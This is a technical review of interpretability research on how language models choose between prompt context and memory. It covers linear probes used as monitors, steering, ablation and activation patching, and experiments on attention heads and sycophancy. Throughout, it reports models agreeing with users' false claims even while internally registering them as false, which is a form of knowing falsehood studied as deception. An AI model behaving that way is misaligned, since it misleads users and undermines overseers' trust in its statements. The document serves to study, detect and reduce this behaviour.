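# Reading or Editing the Mechanisms by Which Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory

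## What the mechanism is, and what it means to read or edit it

A large language model answers questions from two sources: what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the text of the prompt. The two can conflict. Suppose a model reliably gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a user writes that the capital is Sydney. A process inside the network then determines whether the reply follows the user or the training. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of such networks, have located parts of this process. They read these parts while the model runs to flag suspect replies, or edit them to change the reply.

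A model can arrive at the reply "Sydney" in at least three ways, and they call for different responses. The first is that the prompt contains evidence for it. If the user pastes in a government notice that parliament has moved the capital, the model is right to switch its answer, even if the notice later proves to be a forgery. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the term in-context updating for any revision a model makes in light of information in the prompt. They consider a revision warranted if the support available at the time justified it, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can be true.

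A model may also endorse a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject, even when the user offers nothing to support it. This is factual sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) measures it by posing each question with and without the user's opinion and counting only the difference. Some of that difference may still be warranted updating, because a user's opinion is itself weak evidence. To address this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) elicits a probability from the model under three conditions: with no outside opinion, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. It measures sycophancy as the additional shift when the opinion comes from the user.

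In the remaining case, the model agrees with the user while its internal state marks the claim as false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, starts from the Canberra example and distinguishes "blind agreement", in which the network does not separate correct from incorrect user beliefs, from a "registered-but-overridden" error, in which it separates them but agrees anyway. Pandey reports registered errors in twelve open-weight models. The distinction matters for monitoring because blind agreement would leave no internal signal to read. A registered error probably involves more than a last step suppressing a correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B favored at each layer and found that, with a user's wrong opinion in the prompt, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer.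 Both findings could hold, since a network might mark a claim as false without ever favoring the right answer.

"Truth arbitration" is a descriptive name for whatever process settles such cases, not for a single known component. Most papers describe their subject as knowledge conflict, sycophancy or lying. Work on knowledge conflict often uses cruder prompts than a conversation with a mistaken user. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a prompt stating that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and found that the phrasing of the question could change the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points within one model. They conclude that arbitration between memory and context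 is not a stable property of a model, which is a reason for caution about any reading or edit developed on a single prompt template.

### The parts of the network

Parametric memory is what a model has learned in training and stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves fixed. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the information in the model's prompt. In the example, Canberra comes from parametric memory and Sydney comes from the context.

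Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the network maintains a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for each item in the vocabulary, and those scores determine whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" comes next. In the formulas below, h stands for the residual stream at one layer and one position. Values like h, which the network computes afresh for each prompt,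 are called activations.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and each head reads from the residual stream at some positions and writes to it at another. For example, a head could carry "Sydney" from the user's sentence to the position where the answer begins. Elhage and colleagues stress that heads add their outputs independently. An experimenter can therefore delete one head's output without changing the other heads in that layer, although later layers will receive a different input and their outputs may change.

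### Reading: probes, monitors and their error rates

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or of the model's behavior from activations. The most common kind is linear. It computes a score

s = w·h + b,

where w is a vector as long as h, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Researchers fit w and b on labeled examples, such as activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. The vector w then gives a direction in activation space, and the score rises as h extends further along it.

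A probe becomes a monitor when someone sets a threshold and flags every reply whose score exceeds it. The model stays the same, and so does its reply unless someone acts on the flag. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitor" more broadly, for any trusted system that flags behaviors in another model, including a second language model that reads the transcript. A linear probe takes far less compute than a second language model, since the activations already exist and the probe adds only one multiplication per vector entry.

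Researchers can grade such detectors by recall, the share of sycophantic replies flagged, and false positive rate, the share of other replies flagged. Suppose a probe gives four sycophantic replies scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five other replies scores of 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 5, it flags three of the four sycophantic replies (75% recall) and one of the five others (a 20% false positive rate). Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all four sycophantic replies but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

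AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The four positive and five negative replies form 20 such pairs. The positives scoring 9 and 8 each outscore all five negatives, the one scoring 6 outscores four, and the one scoring 3 outscores three. The positive therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negatives above positives.

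A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor if the behavior it detects is rare. In one test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a probe caught 94% of false denials of a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3% of true ones. At those rates, a monitor checking 10,000 replies, 100 of them lies, would catch 94 lies and raise 297 false alarms, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Pandey says a deployed monitor for sycophancy or lying needs an AUROC of roughly 0.9 and few false positives.

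### Editing: steering, ablation and pruning

An edit is any change to activations or weights that aims to alter behavior. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv.

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is toward or away from the behavior. Researchers commonly use a mean difference for v, which is the average activation on one class of examples minus the average on the other. Pandey's sycophancy direction, for example, is computed from 200 pairs of prompts in which the user's stated opinion is either wrong or correct. Researchers also choose where to add the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) injects it about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt.

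Directional ablation removes whatever component of h lies along a chosen direction:

h becomes h − (u·h)u,

where u is a vector of length one. In two dimensions, take h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then u·h = 2, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along u is zero. Steering the same h with v = u and α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along u is 5. Steering thus shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting point, while ablation brings each one to the same value along u. *Centered Ablation* (2026) writes the operation with an adjustable strength, h − s(u·h)u, so that s = 1 is full removal and a negative s amplifies the component.

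Ablation during the run is equivalent to a permanent change in the weights, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. If W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, replacing it with W − uuᵀW prevents it from writing anything along u. Doing this to every such matrix has the same effect as subtracting the component along u each time.

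Other edits target parts of the network instead of directions. Researchers silence an attention head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero. Shapira and colleagues prune only 1,000 weights in models that have billions.

### What each use has to achieve

A monitor only needs a signal that predicts the behavior on the inputs where the monitor will run, even if that signal has no influence on the reply. An edit, however, has to act on a cause of the behavior. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a representation can predict a behavior without helping to produce it, and removing such a representation would not change the behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found in three model families that the vector that reads a concept best is not in general the vector that steers it best.

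Researchers test whether a direction causes a behavior by adding the direction and by removing it. The direction is sufficient if adding it produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it abolishes the behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs both tests. For the removal test, it projects the direction out at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can restore a component removed at only one. It also ablates a random direction for comparison. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data but left the behavior in place, so the effect of the chosen direction did not come just from disturbing the network. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when several components do the same job and the rest compensate for a missing one.

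An edit must also leave most other behavior unchanged, which is often the harder condition to meet. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering direction meant to reduce sycophantic agreement. Under neutrally worded prompts, it also cut the model's agreement with correct statements of fact from 100% to 70%. The edited model therefore gives worse answers to users who were correct, whereas a monitor with a comparable flaw would raise false alarms that a reviewer can dismiss, without changing the model's replies. Editing a model can also interfere with monitoring it, since the edit may disturb the activations that the monitor reads.

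### Error, sycophancy and deception

To judge whether a monitor should have flagged a false reply, we first need to know whether the reply was a mistake or a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare the model's statement, its belief and the truth. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt presses it to say otherwise. A model is inaccurate when its belief doesn't match the truth. It lies when its statement doesn't match its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. A model that came to believe from bad data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, a referee who makes a bad call because he sincerely but wrongly believes there was a bribe. A lie detector should not flag either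 case.

Sycophantic replies can fall into more than one category of this scheme. If the model still believes the answer is Canberra but answers Sydney, the reply is false according to its own belief. If the user's claim has changed that belief, the reply is a poorly supported revision, not a lie. Asking the question again without the user's claim does not fully separate the two cases, because it reveals the belief in a different context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe telling Google's Gemini model in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. It was so hard to make Gemini abandon this identity that they think the prompt had changed its belief. Ren and colleagues leave out prompts that announce "new evidence" for the same reason. This difficulty directly affects probes, because a probe can be no better than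 the labels used to fit and test it.

The deception that most worries safety researchers is narrower than saying something false. Smith and colleagues use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to make another party believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They set sycophancy aside because they think ordinary behavioral tests can measure it and further training can probably reduce it. Much of the detection literature targets a category between these two. Hollinsworth and colleagues study knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Pandey likewise makes no claim about intent and uses "lying" only for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false assertions.

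These categories need not share a signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. Each probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. But the probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its own earlier answer to match a user's. A probe trained on all the categories together detected these lies well, so the information was present in the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) similarly found little overlap between its sycophancy direction and the "truthful" directions of earlier work. A probe trained only on statements about geography could therefore fail to detect when a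 model goes along with a user's false claim about Sydney.

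## Circuit-tracing experiments: which parts settle a conflict between prompt and memory

A signal that predicts whether a model will answer from memory or context may not influence that choice. To test for influence, researchers also alter one component's output and measure how the answer changes. These experiments have traced both knowledge conflicts and sycophancy to fairly small parts of the network, though the parts identified differ between experiments.

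### Patching one head at a time

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" A model can reply Rome from the context or Paris from memory. They compared each prompt with a control in which a placeholder replaces the false answer, here Rome. Only that word differs, so it must cause any difference between the two runs.

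Activation patching uses such a pair in three steps:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the conflicting prompt and note how far Rome's score exceeds that of Paris.
3. Run the conflicting prompt again, but replace one head's output with the stored one, and let all later layers compute as usual.

Suppose Rome leads by 3 points in the conflicting run and trails by 2 in the control run, and that it leads by 2 after the swap. The swap has then closed 1 of the 5 points between the two runs:

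(2 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.2.

A value of 0 would mean that the head made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that swapping that head alone undid the effect of the false sentence.

This result doesn't show how the head has its effect, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains. The head may write "Rome" directly into the vector that produces the answer, or it may write something that a later head uses. Path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), distinguishes these cases. In the third step, the experimenter also freezes every other head at its output on the conflicting prompt, so the swap can't change those outputs. If Rome's lead now stays at 2.9, the head has almost no direct effect, and the rest of its influence must run through later heads. The experimenter can then patch the route to each of those heads in turn and work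 backward through the network.

The results of both techniques apply to a particular set of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, include the dataset in the definition of a behavior because a component may act differently on different kinds of text. They also found that plausible explanations can prove incomplete under strict tests. In a two-layer model, the simplest account of how certain heads copy repeated text explained only 28% of those heads' effect, and 49% after they added more paths.

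### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues first tested parts larger than individual attention heads. Each transformer layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without moving information between positions. In GPT-2 XL, removing MLP outputs hurt the answer mainly in the early layers, while removing attention outputs at the last token hurt it in the middle and late layers. The researchers then cut individual attention links. When the model was answering from memory, cutting the link from the last token to the false capital made the memory answer more likely, and cutting the link from the last token to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely.

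The late layers thus seemed to receive two answers from different places. Jin and colleagues distinguished memory heads, which supply the remembered answer, from context heads, which supply the answer in the prompt, and suggested that the two groups are mutually exclusive during a conflict. On this account, the conflict arises where their outputs merge.

The researchers tested this account by deleting attention heads. Across eight models, deleting heads that worked against the memory answer raised the average share of memory answers on questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Deleting heads that worked against the context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The method of ranking heads mattered a good deal. In GPT-2 XL, deleting heads ranked by gradients, which estimate sensitivity without isolating one head from the others, raised the share of memory answers only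 from 59.2% to 72.4%. Deleting heads ranked by path patching raised it to 97.9%.

Pruning these heads also increased answers from memory on other kinds of question, but by less. In GPT-2 XL, pruning heads found on questions about capitals raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset about countries. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that these heads may have other functions and that they had not examined how pruning affects the model's other abilities. The mechanism may also depend on the prompt. In one of their experiments, the prompt contained both the true and the false capital, and GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from memory.

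### Heads that switch roles

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested the same attention heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on false claims presented either as one bare sentence or as a fluent passage with supporting detail. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a bare sentence, two had the opposite effect after a coherent passage. Removing them lowered the context answer's probability by 0.17 and 0.13, respectively, and raised the memory answer's probability by 0.09 and 0.07.

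Li and colleagues describe this as half of the top "context heads" becoming "memory heads". By Jin and colleagues' definition, the labels should probably be swapped, since removing a context head should make the model less likely to give the context answer. The important result is the reversal of sign, which does not depend on the labels.

Edits that help individually can also interfere with one another when combined. Given coherent false passages, the unedited model assigned the memory answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone.

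Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer toy transformer that has one head per layer and performs two tasks, recalling a stored fact about a subject and copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Its second-layer head serves both tasks. Let C₁ and C₂ be the strengths with which this head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ the strengths with which it then writes the copied word and the stored fact. When a prompt sets the tasks against each other, the model gives the stored fact if

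exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄

and the copied word otherwise. Now suppose copying wins, and an experimenter labels both heads as context heads and deletes them. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and would have recalled the fact. Deleting it as well removes the very answer that the experimenter wanted.

The remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), has two stages. The first scores each head on four examples spanning several kinds of conflict, and keeps a head only if amplifying it, or suppressing it, never hurts the desired answer in any of those kinds. In the second stage, the model runs once unchanged while JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads, typically about five. The model then runs again, and JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a positive or negative sign. Because the correction comes from the unchanged run, it doesn't depend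 on how editing one head changes the input to the next.

The table gives average accuracy for Gemma-2b on six sets of facts, where the correct answer is always the one in memory.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Pruning by the method of Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
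| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Pruning worked better in Llama 2 7B, where it nearly matched JuICE on single false sentences (82.0% against 82.5%) but scored much lower on coherent passages (54.5% against 83.0%). JuICE requires an additional run of the model, and someone has to decide beforehand whether memory or the prompt should win. The prompt was always wrong in these tests, but a model with the same edit would presumably also ignore a correct passage that updated an outdated fact.

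### What tips the balance

How strongly a model has learned a fact affects whether it follows the context or its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases where the model is already drawing on its own knowledge, for instance because it stated its answer before seeing the contradiction. Across five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%. Llama followed the context 85% of the time for weakly learned facts and 54% of the time for strongly learned ones.

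Popularity matters less consistently in the simpler prompts that Fouilhé and colleagues used. In 17 of their 31 models, the memorized capital had a greater advantage for more frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such relationship. Larger models relied more on memory overall. A coherent false passage raised the probability of the context answer in every model, while irrelevant text had inconsistent effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of context answers in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 in some Ministral models.

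Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also changes how much a model relies on context or memory. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after this training. The untuned models followed a single false sentence in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned models did so in 22% to 37%. When the context was a coherent false passage, both versions followed it at least 88% of the time. The resistance added by tuning therefore applies mainly to bare assertions. The effect may also differ between models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training made Ministral's Instruct models rely on memory more, by 21 points on average, and made Qwen3 rely on it less, by 13.

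The heads changed much less than the behavior. Pandere and colleagues found that most of the important heads were the same before and after tuning, and that only two or three per model family changed role. They then strengthened or suppressed heads in six ways in each of six models, and the rate of following the context moved in the predicted direction all 36 times. In the untuned models, suppressing five context heads reduced that rate by 31 to 83 percentage points, whereas suppressing random late heads left it almost unchanged. They conclude that tools built on an untuned model should transfer to its tuned version. That conclusion fits their evidence, but it concerns a change in the model, whereas Li and colleagues' reversals appeared when only the prompt changed.

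### Conflicts between two memories

A conflict can also lie within a model's memory, if the model learned contradictory facts in training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two versions of their biography, which disagreed on, say, the university they attended. Each model had a twin trained on the same people without the contradictions. Patching activations from the twin into the model trained on contradictions removes the need for a second prompt that differs from the first in only one respect.

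In GPT-2 XL, the conflicted model and its twin grew more confident at the same pace until layer 40 of 48. After that, the conflicted model became less certain, while its twin continued to converge on its answer. Patching the best single layer changed the conflicted models' answers in 21% to 67% of fictional cases and 14% to 43% of cases about real people and events, depending on the model. Intervening on 30 attention heads across several layers was more effective, with a version of JuICE changing 84% to 99% of fictional answers and 48% to 78% of real ones.

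Pham and colleagues had to choose those 30 heads separately for each conflict. When they looked for heads that mattered in at least half of all cases, patching them changed at most 52% of fictional and 29% of real answers, and far fewer in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve each competing fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer, with no general mechanism for resolving conflicts. Their search was coarse and covered only attention heads, so it could have missed a shared mechanism. Still, the result seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' claim that their heads are universal. The same heads may be able to copy any fact from a prompt, whereas each fact in memory may have its own retrieval pathway, which could explain the difference.

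### Heads that carry a user's opinion

In sycophancy, the competing answer comes from the user. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied multiple-choice science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion. A third version of each question contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so the right answer moved from D to B, for example. This also changes the letter the model outputs, but because the correct letter has changed. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of an opinion from ordinary answer retrieval.

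In Llama, patching in the last token's residual stream from the plain prompt reversed the effect of exchanged letters only from layer 17 onward, but began to reverse the effect of the user's opinion around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model selects an answer. Patching individual heads revealed late "answer retrieval heads" that mattered in both comparisons and early "opinion heads" that mattered only when the prompt included an opinion. Probes on the output of the answer retrieval heads recovered whichever answer the model was about to give, right or wrong. Probes on the opinion heads recovered the user's answer but not the correct one.

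The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues transplanted an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original user's answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did.

They edited these heads in two ways. First, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the plain prompt. Replacing the outputs of the top four heads in Llama reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Replacing those of the top ten left 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. The starting rate was 100% because of how they selected the questions. At least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer on 33% of the questions it otherwise reliably answered correctly. This patch removes only what the opinion contributed, but it needs a second run without the opinion.

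Ablation, the second edit, also removes anything else the head does. Ablating one opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, where more heads share the signal, ablating the best single head raised accuracy by 16 and 18 points, with losses on plain questions of no more than about 5. Ablating several heads together removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama with little further loss. However, accuracy on plain questions that the model already answered correctly is a narrow measure of side effects and doesn't cover open-ended conversation.

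Eight of Llama's top ten heads also ranked in the top ten when the questions had no answer letters, when the user gave the wrong answer only after the model had replied, and when the user described the wrong answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. But only four of the ten remained when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Other heads replaced the rest, and several of them encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi and colleagues, who studied this kind of reversal, also found that steering worked best in a small set of middle-layer heads. Pandey found heads shared by sycophancy and lying using another comparison, between wrong and correct opinions. Chen and colleagues think those heads probably track truth rather than opinion.

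Seven of Llama's ten opinion heads were already among the top ten before instruction tuning, but tuning more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's top ten. The retrieval heads hardly changed. This agrees with Pandere and colleagues' finding that tuning adjusts existing heads. However, their tuned models resisted bare false statements more than before, which seems to conflict with the stronger effect of the opinion heads here. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared only questions on which both the tuned and untuned models gave in, so their figures measure how strongly the heads act when a model gives in, not how often it does.

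### A single matrix, or several kinds of sycophancy

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, places sycophancy in an MLP and not in attention. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

each of which reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u to its output, with strength σ. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël reports that the strongest parts of a single MLP matrix mediate sycophancy. Shrinking them reduced it by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying them raised it by 18 points on neutral inputs. The exception was Mistral 7B, in which the behavior is spread over many parts of the matrix and the edit fails.

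The strongest parts of a matrix are likely to serve many purposes besides sycophancy. Noël finds in a companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, that strong compression harms some of the model's other abilities more than others, and proposes a limit on the edit's strength, calculated from the weights alone. Within such limits, one small Gemma model became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

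Noël's account and the one based on opinion heads could both be true. Heads might bring the user's opinion to the final position and an MLP might turn it into agreement, or an edit to an MLP might change the input the heads depend on. Chen and colleagues did not patch individual MLPs, so their results cannot rule out either possibility. In both accounts, Mistral is less localized than Llama. The results on capitals, contradictory biographies and user opinions also broadly agree that the final answer takes shape in the second half of the network, although a user's opinion begins to have an effect earlier.

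Other work suggests there may not be a single mechanism. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by style. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to play a character that was warm and accommodating, flattering, or conflict-avoidant, and tested each character on 948 social situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the style 58% of the time, while probes on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward.

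Each style came with its own instructions, which made perfect separation easier to achieve. Probes still reached 97% when the situation alone evoked the style, although Jain and colleagues allow that the probes may be picking up regularities in the wording. The styles were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the relevant directions there barely affected the output. Removing them a few layers later had 80 times as much effect, so the layer where the styles were easiest to read was the wrong one to edit.

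Jain and colleagues tested 96 heads and found 26 that mattered more for the warm style than for flattery or avoiding conflict, but none that were specific to either of those two. Even the warm style's most important heads together accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect. Adding flattery's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavior. Removing those directions had little effect, which suggests that the network has other ways to produce flattery.

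### Using a head's label on new prompts

Labels such as "context head" or "opinion head" summarize what a head did on certain prompts, which limits both uses. Suppose a developer tests a head with one-sentence contradictions, finds that it favors memory, and builds a monitor on that result. If the head is one of those that switch roles, the monitor would misjudge long retrieved documents, where a false claim usually comes with supporting detail. A monitor based on opinion heads should cope with rewordings of an opinion but would probably miss many cases where a model backs down after "Are you sure?" It might also raise false alarms when the user is right, because opinion heads indicate which answer the user prefers, and Chen and colleagues tested them only with users who were wrong.

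Chen and colleagues found that some of the heads that work against the correct answer after "Are you sure?" support it when the user names a specific wrong answer. Silencing these heads to help a model resist vague doubt could therefore make it more likely to accept a specific false claim. Nobody has yet tested whether it does.

JuICE's selection rule offers a partial safeguard, since it keeps a head only if its effect has the same sign under every kind of conflict in the sample. A developer could choose the heads for a monitor in the same way, but the rule excludes many components. When Li and colleagues removed whole blocks of Gemma-2b, the removal favored memory on all three types of prompt (clean prompts, single false sentences and coherent passages) for only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and 1 of the 26 MLPs.

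## A case where the same attention heads were both read and silenced

Researchers usually read a signal and edit it in separate experiments, with different models and prompts, which makes reading and editing hard to compare. Pandey read and edited the same attention heads. Pandey searched for these heads in twelve open-weight models from five labs, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main editing experiments covered seven models, and the analyses of probes and directions covered six. The results are the main evidence for the claim that a sycophantic model detects the user's error but agrees anyway.

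### Finding the shared heads

Pandey built two tasks from trivia questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. In the sycophancy task, a user states one of the answers and asks, "Am I correct?" In the factual-lying task, the model must say whether a statement containing one of the answers is true or false. This second task tests how the model processes a false statement that no user has endorsed. Its name is misleading because the task involves no lie. The tasks used different questions, so a head couldn't rank highly on both just by responding to particular facts.

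For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their outputs differed between wrong and correct answers, and then compared the top heads from the two rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads. Two lists of 15 drawn at random would share about one (15²/208). In Llama-3.1-70B, the lists shared 57 of 72 heads, where random lists would again share about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

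Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer to check whether the overlap arose only because some layers produce large differences on every task. The real overlap stayed far above the shuffled overlap in all eight models tested. Path patching also showed that links between heads had nearly the same pattern of influence in sycophancy, factual lying and a third task that instructed the model to lie (correlations above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B).

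To check that the heads also influence the answer, Pandey patched them one at a time in three of the smaller models and ranked them again by their effect. The old and new lists shared 10 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than chance predicts, but it is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism in that model. Patching heads individually would have taken too much computation in the largest models, so their rankings are based on output differences and coarser tests of whole groups of heads.

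The shared signal is also broader than "this statement is wrong". In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. Of the top 100 features for sycophancy, 41 were also in the top 100 for factual lying, but 24 were in the top 100 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Part of the overlap therefore seems to come from evaluating text in general.

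### Silencing the heads

When Pandey set the outputs of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%. Its factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

Removing Pandey's "sycophancy" direction increases sycophancy because of how the direction was computed, as the average activation when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right. The user states a belief in both cases, so the subtraction cancels the effect of stating one and leaves whatever marks the belief as false. For example, if the component along this direction averages 4 for wrong claims and 1 for correct ones, and later layers produce disagreement when it exceeds 2.5, then setting it to 0 makes the model agree with both. Silencing opinion heads had the opposite effect because Chen and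 colleagues found those heads by comparing prompts with and without an opinion. A developer who removed a "sycophancy direction" without checking which contrast produced it could make a model more sycophantic.

The table shows the effect of zeroing the shared heads in six models. Each figure is the change in the score for agreeing minus the score for disagreeing, so a positive number means more agreement with false claims. The control heads have output weights of the same size as the shared heads.

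| Model | Shared heads silenced | Control heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In Mistral-7B, the shared heads had only about 1.5 times the effect of the controls. In Qwen3-8B the effect reversed, and agreement with false claims fell by 61 percentage points. Pandey links such reversals to each model's starting balance between agreement and disagreement, but a developer can't use this to predict which way a new model will move.

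Even within one model, the role of these heads depends on which other heads are active. Pandey silenced every attention head in Gemma-2-2B, then restored the shared heads in order of importance. Restoring two was enough to return sycophancy to its usual level. The shared heads can therefore support agreement when the other heads are silenced, even though they can restrain it in the intact model.

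In the two 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages, a gentler edit than zeroing, caused no statistically significant change in sycophancy, so this test did not show that the heads were necessary. But patching in the heads' outputs from prompts with correct claims closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, while patching random heads closed almost none of it. Removing the direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B.

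Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, since the shared heads make up only about 1% of all heads and others may carry the same signal. That would fit Jain and colleagues' finding that removing a sycophantic style's main directions also had little effect. Redundancy is plausible, but if it leads us to expect the test to fail, a failure can't count against the theory. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey adds that a starting rate of 3.5% left little room for change. That explanation is weak, because the expected change was an increase, and removing the direction produced a large one. At this scale, the evidence for a direction that helps the model resist false claims is stronger than the evidence for a special role for these heads.

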